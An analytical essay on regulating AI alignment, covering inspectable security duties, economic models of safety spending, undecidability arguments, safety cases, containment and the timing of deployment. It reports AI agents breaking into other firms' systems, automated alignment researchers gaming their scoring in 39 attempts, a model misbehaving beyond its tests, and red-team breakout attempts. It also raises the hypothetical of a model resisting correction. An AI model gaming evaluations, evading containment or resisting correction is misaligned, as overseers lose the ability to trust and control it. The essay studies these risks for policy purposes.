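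The argument for learning before regulating assumes that early mistakes will do little harm. Guha and colleagues compare the alarm about AI with a 2010 scare over synthetic biology, when the predicted disasters did not happen. That comparison looks weaker now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. But setting a standard is still difficult, and even a government that is more worried than it was in 2024 cannot license models based on their alignment without a way to measure it.

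### Duties that an inspector can check

Some duties do not require anyone to measure alignment. A developer could fulfil all of them and still release a misaligned model, but these duties can limit the damage and help outsiders notice the problem sooner.

**Security.** An inspector can find out who can copy a model's files, whether test environments are connected to the internet, and whether the developer keeps complete records of what its agents do. The inspector can also hire specialists to try to break in. These precautions are worth having whether or not the model is aligned, because a thief could misuse an aligned model and good isolation reduces the harm a misaligned one can do. The required level of security has to rise as models become more capable. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person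 guiding each step, so a test environment that withstands human attackers may not contain such a model.

A regulator can compare a developer's incident reports with the developer's internal records, complaints from victims and disclosures by employees. It can check whether a report arrived within 72 hours without deciding why the model misbehaved. It should not use the number of reports as a safety score, because that would penalise the developers with the best monitoring and give the others a reason to look less closely. Penalising late or missing reports avoids this problem.

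**Access for evaluators.** A law can list what a developer must give evaluators and for how long, and an inspector can ask the evaluators whether they received it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could protect trade secrets and still guarantee evaluators the right to publish their conclusions about danger.

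## What incentives can do when no reliable method exists

An inspector can check whether a developer isolates its test systems, but cannot make it use an alignment method that nobody has invented. Sceptics of regulation and subsidies sometimes call alignment an irreducible technical challenge, meaning one that no policy can remove. The phrase can stand for three different claims:

- **Alignment is impossible in principle.** Grants for alignment methods would then be wasted, and governments could only limit how powerful AI systems become and what people let them control.
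- **Alignment is possible but unsolved.** Research would then be worth paying for. Until it succeeds, someone has to decide whether each new system is safe enough to use without a solution.
- **Researchers will not solve alignment in the time available.** More research money would then help only if it sped up the work enough, or if developers slowed down to wait for it.

### When safety spending achieves almost nothing

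In the model of the developer's choice, *k* was 0.01, so a million dollars of safety work removed about 1% of the remaining risk. If no reliable method exists, *k* may be close to zero. Suppose it is 0.00001. With a 10% risk of a $100 billion disaster, the first million dollars of safety work reduces society's expected loss by only

$100 billion × 10% × 0.00001 = $100,000

Even a developer that bears the full $100 billion in harm would spend nothing, because each dollar it spent would reduce its expected loss by only ten cents. The risk stays at 10% and the expected harm at $10 billion.

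Other instruments that act on safety spending also fail. With a 95% tax credit, a million dollars of safety work costs the developer $50,000 but saves it only $5,000 if it has $5 billion at stake. A rule that makes it spend $461 million lowers the risk from 10% to about 9.95%, which prevents $46 million of expected harm. Under Judge Hand's test, a developer that spends nothing is not negligent, because the precautions it omits cost ten times the expected harm they would prevent.

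Incentives can still influence whether the developer releases the system, delays it or stops work on it. Suppose the system would earn $4 billion and is worth the same to society before counting harm. If a developer has $5 billion at stake and its expected loss from a disaster is $500 million, it releases the system and expects to keep $3.5 billion. The total expected harm is $10 billion, so society expects a net loss of $6 billion. A developer that had to bear the full $10 billion would hold the system back.

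Research can raise *k*, but developers may not use the result. The table shows the risk that remains after a developer chooses its safety spending, assuming it releases the system.

| Effect of safety spending (*k*) | Developer bears $5 billion | Developer bears $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.1% |

Improving *k* a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, changes nothing if the developer has only $5 billion at stake, because a million dollars of safety work still saves it just $500,000. A developer that bears the full loss would spend $2.3 billion and cut the risk to 1%. At this stage, reducing the risk of a released system takes both research and regulation.

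Regulation also makes developers want the research. With *k* at 0.001, a developer that bears the full loss can release the $4 billion system, which it could not do before, and expect to keep about $700 million. With *k* at 0.01, it expects to keep $3.4 billion. The developer with $5 billion at stake gains nothing from the weaker method and only $239 million from the better one, because it was going to release the system anyway.

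### What Rice's theorem rules out

The usual argument that alignment is impossible in principle relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that people have already written a "judge", a program that can tell whether any given output is acceptable. Suppose that someone also claims to have a verifier, which can examine any AI program and report whether its outputs will always satisfy the judge. The claim fails as follows:

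1. A programmer writes a new program that contains a copy of the verifier.
2. The new program runs the verifier on its own code.
3. If the verifier answers "aligned", the program produces an unacceptable output. If the verifier answers "misaligned", the program produces only acceptable ones.

The verifier is wrong in both cases, so a verifier that works on every program cannot exist.

However, a developer only has to check the system it is building, not every possible system, and it can design that system to be easy to check. Melo and colleagues propose building systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Programmers already do this on a small scale. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as specified. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for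 individual programs.

A neural network that runs once performs a fixed number of calculations, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. In practice there are far too many inputs to test. An input of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of ordinary text, can take some 10⁹⁰ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest a more practical design in which a judge checks each output before release and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This guarantees outputs that the judge accepts, but nobody has a judge that recognises every harmful output. An agent runs the network in a loop and may never stop, so Melo and colleagues would also limit the number of steps.

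In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed system could be verified at one moment, although the computation may be far too long to carry out. For systems that modify themselves, however, he argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property that holds today will survive the next modification. Using a second AI as a supervisor does not solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be a general system that needs verifying.

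This argument again rules out a method that works in every case, but a developer could still permit only modifications it can prove safe, or check every new version before using it. The argument does support letting a model's approval lapse when the developer retrains it. The mathematics is also in dispute. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

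The theorem therefore means that a regulator should ask each developer for evidence about its own system rather than wait for a universal alignment test. It doesn't show that alignment is impossible. No one knows yet whether it is possible to build a system that is both easy to check and as capable as today's frontier models, and computability theory does not answer that question.

### Forcing an invention

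If alignment is possible but unsolved, a government might order developers to solve it. Such technology-forcing rules set a standard that no existing product meets. The best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new American cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides from 1976. The penalty was up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost, so manufacturers could not afford to pay it and keep selling cars that failed the standard.

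Carmakers said they could not meet the deadlines, but they had existing technology to build on. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for car exhaust in the 1950s, and companies already used similar devices on forklifts. The exhaust flows over a metal such as platinum, which helps turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. The main obstacle was lead in petrol, which ruined the catalyst, so the government required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.

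The deadlines still slipped. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to delay them in 1972, but granted an extra year in 1973 after a federal court sent the decision back. Further extensions followed, and in 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the carbon monoxide deadline to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. But the temporary standards for 1975 were strict enough that most new American cars that year had catalytic converters.

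The Clean Air Act forced carmakers to improve and mass-produce the catalytic converter, a device whose principle engineers already understood. A similar rule for AI could work well for security or monitoring, where developers know roughly what to build. It is less likely to produce a reliable alignment method, because nobody has an equivalent of Houdry's converter to start from. Inspectors could also measure the pollution in a car's exhaust, but no instrument measures alignment. When a deadline slipped, Americans breathed dirty air for another year or two, which was harmful, but Congress could still try again.

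A requirement that no one yet knows how to meet can encourage research without making it succeed on time. In 1990, California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free. The rule encouraged battery research, but the state dropped that requirement in 1996 because batteries were not good enough.

A government could avoid this problem by setting a milestone instead of a date. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports such a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone", however long that took. Developers held back by the limit would press for an easier milestone, much as carmakers pressed for later deadlines, so the rules would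 need to prevent them from weakening it. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, which leaves little time to agree on a milestone.

Arbel would start with subsidies. He thinks good safety standards can't be written yet because researchers know too little about how to make models safe, and he expects subsidised research to supply that knowledge. Courts could then treat the resulting best practices as reasonable care, and legislators could require them. Seat belts followed this order, since Volvo made its three-point belt standard nine years before federal law required belts in new American cars. But nine years is a long time in AI, and developers still need a reason not to release dangerous systems while the research continues.

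### Research by machines

Research might go faster if AI systems could do much of it themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in August. They built automated researchers from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and had them try to reduce ten failures, each in a small model that showed it. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

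Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote the code. After a monitor approved the code, the researcher used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The researchers could read each other's findings before trying again.

The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. It was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement. The scoring program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

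For all ten failures, the top method improved on the original model on an extra benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

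The comparison favours the automated researchers because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They found that giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that the automated researchers needed little guidance on this kind of problem.

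Each machine cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the chips that trained the models.

In a harder test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of audit both to guide the work and to score it.

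Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but a model that tried harder to hide its cheating would be more difficult to catch.

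The method's largest limitation is that it needs a benchmark to improve on. Suppose that, of the 10% risk in the economic model, eight percentage points come from failures that researchers can measure and two from failures that nobody has noticed. Automated research that eliminated every measurable failure would still leave a 2% risk, 20 times what society wants. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

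Resolution is also relying on automation, with help from its $160 million grant, but is less hopeful about the timing. Its founders use "Alignment is not on track" as a heading in their founding statement, although they write in the text only that this is unclear. They are encouraged that AI agents can now run experiments and that frontier models have begun to settle open mathematical problems. But they think models still lack the judgment to choose which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that mistakes in such work are hard to catch. They are not confident that automation will succeed in time, even if the AIs doing the research are honest.

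### Requiring an argument before training

When nobody has a reliable method, a government can require developers to explain why a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A developer with no effective precautions could not honestly make such a case for a dangerous model, so the requirement would stop the project without telling the developer how much to spend.

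OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

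According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The developer would also need to be able to trace where it had used a misaligned model's output, such as to train another model.

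*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) illustrates how much such an argument has to establish. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result, which is meant to reward the system that gives correct answers. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium, where it can gain little by changing its strategy.
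- At such an equilibrium, it makes mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases.
- Its error rate will not rise above a set limit as it continues to learn during use.
- At that error rate, it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim is especially demanding for an agent. An agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 makes about 100 mistakes in a million actions. That may be tolerable if only many mistakes together could cause a disaster, but not if a single mistake could.

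A safety case is also only as good as the people who examine it. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork, so they missed serious design flaws.

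OpenAI's managers might make the same mistake, and they also have a commercial interest in approving the run. A law could give the veto to outside reviewers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks that fully carrying it out would be a great improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint safety standards body by early 2027. It could set common requirements for safety cases, though the companies would be writing the standards for their own work.

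### The case for ordinary engineering

Some researchers think developers can manage without a complete solution. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares aligning early AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers keep badly aimed balls out of the gutter. Developers could similarly build several safeguards that detect a misaligned model and let them correct it. In the economic model, *k* would then be well above zero even though alignment remained unsolved.

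This view is more plausible if AI improves gradually, so that developers learn something about each generation from the one before. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump but now sees it as one point in a continuous process.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides an example from July. Employees had limited access to a new model that could work for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

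thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objects that a developer that keeps patching one problem after another is sitting on a "time bomb". Developers can patch only the failures they see, so the failures that remain may increasingly be those that their tests miss. The approach also has to work many times. If each new generation has a 95% chance of revealing its dangerous faults before they cause a disaster, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is only about 60%.

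Developers' assessments of current models are often reassuring. In 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, though not completely negligible, risk that sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model would contribute to a catastrophe. This is consistent with Resolution's pessimism, which concerns systems far more capable than people. A model can be low-risk because it is aligned, too weak to do much damage, or well contained by its developer, but only alignment would still protect people from a system that could defeat every outside control.

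OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on containment during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Containment is easier to test and improve than alignment, so spending on it probably has a much higher *k*. But a model that never leaves its sandbox has little use, and the company acknowledges alignment becomes more important as it gives models wider access.

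### When delay is worth its cost

Delay can be valuable even if it makes no system safer, because people may learn whether the system is dangerous before they commit to it. Suppose a system is worth $12 billion over its lifetime, of which $1.5 billion comes in the first year. There is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that will cause a $100 billion disaster. The expected result depends on how people learn about the flaw:

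| Decision | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | $2 billion |
| Wait a year while research reveals whether the flaw exists | $9.45 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | $0.5 billion |
| Release now, discover any flaw after $5 billion of damage, then withdraw | $10.45 billion |

If a year of research settles the question, society gives up $1.5 billion of benefits but avoids the disaster. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman base their case for slow adoption on this situation. They add that when the possible damage grows in proportion to a technology's power, faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because a disaster would be larger.

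Joshua Gans's argument for speed applies to the last two rows, where the flaw can be found only by using the system. As Guerreiro and colleagues note, the argument depends on people being able to reverse the decision to adopt. In the example, releasing the system now is better than a year of successful research only if the early damage stays below $15 billion.

OpenAI's long-running model fits Gans's case, because the company could cut off its employees' access and repair the model. The Hugging Face breach fits less well, because OpenAI could stop its agents but could not undo the intrusion. Models with published files do not fit at all. A model that behaved well until it was able to resist correction would also give no early warning. Governments could therefore allow fast adoption of systems that people can shut off and whose failures start small, and demand more evidence before anyone releases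 other systems.

How long to wait also depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Reed reports that Resolution's Geoffrey Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years and thinks governments should slow the race now. If developers need three years to build it and researchers need five to learn how to align it, a one-year pause still leaves the researchers a year short, though partial results might reduce the risk. A pause that also stopped alignment research could leave them no better off. Research funding would make the pause more useful, and with a limit like Pachocki's, which stays in place until researchers reach the milestone, governments would not have to guess how long the work will take.
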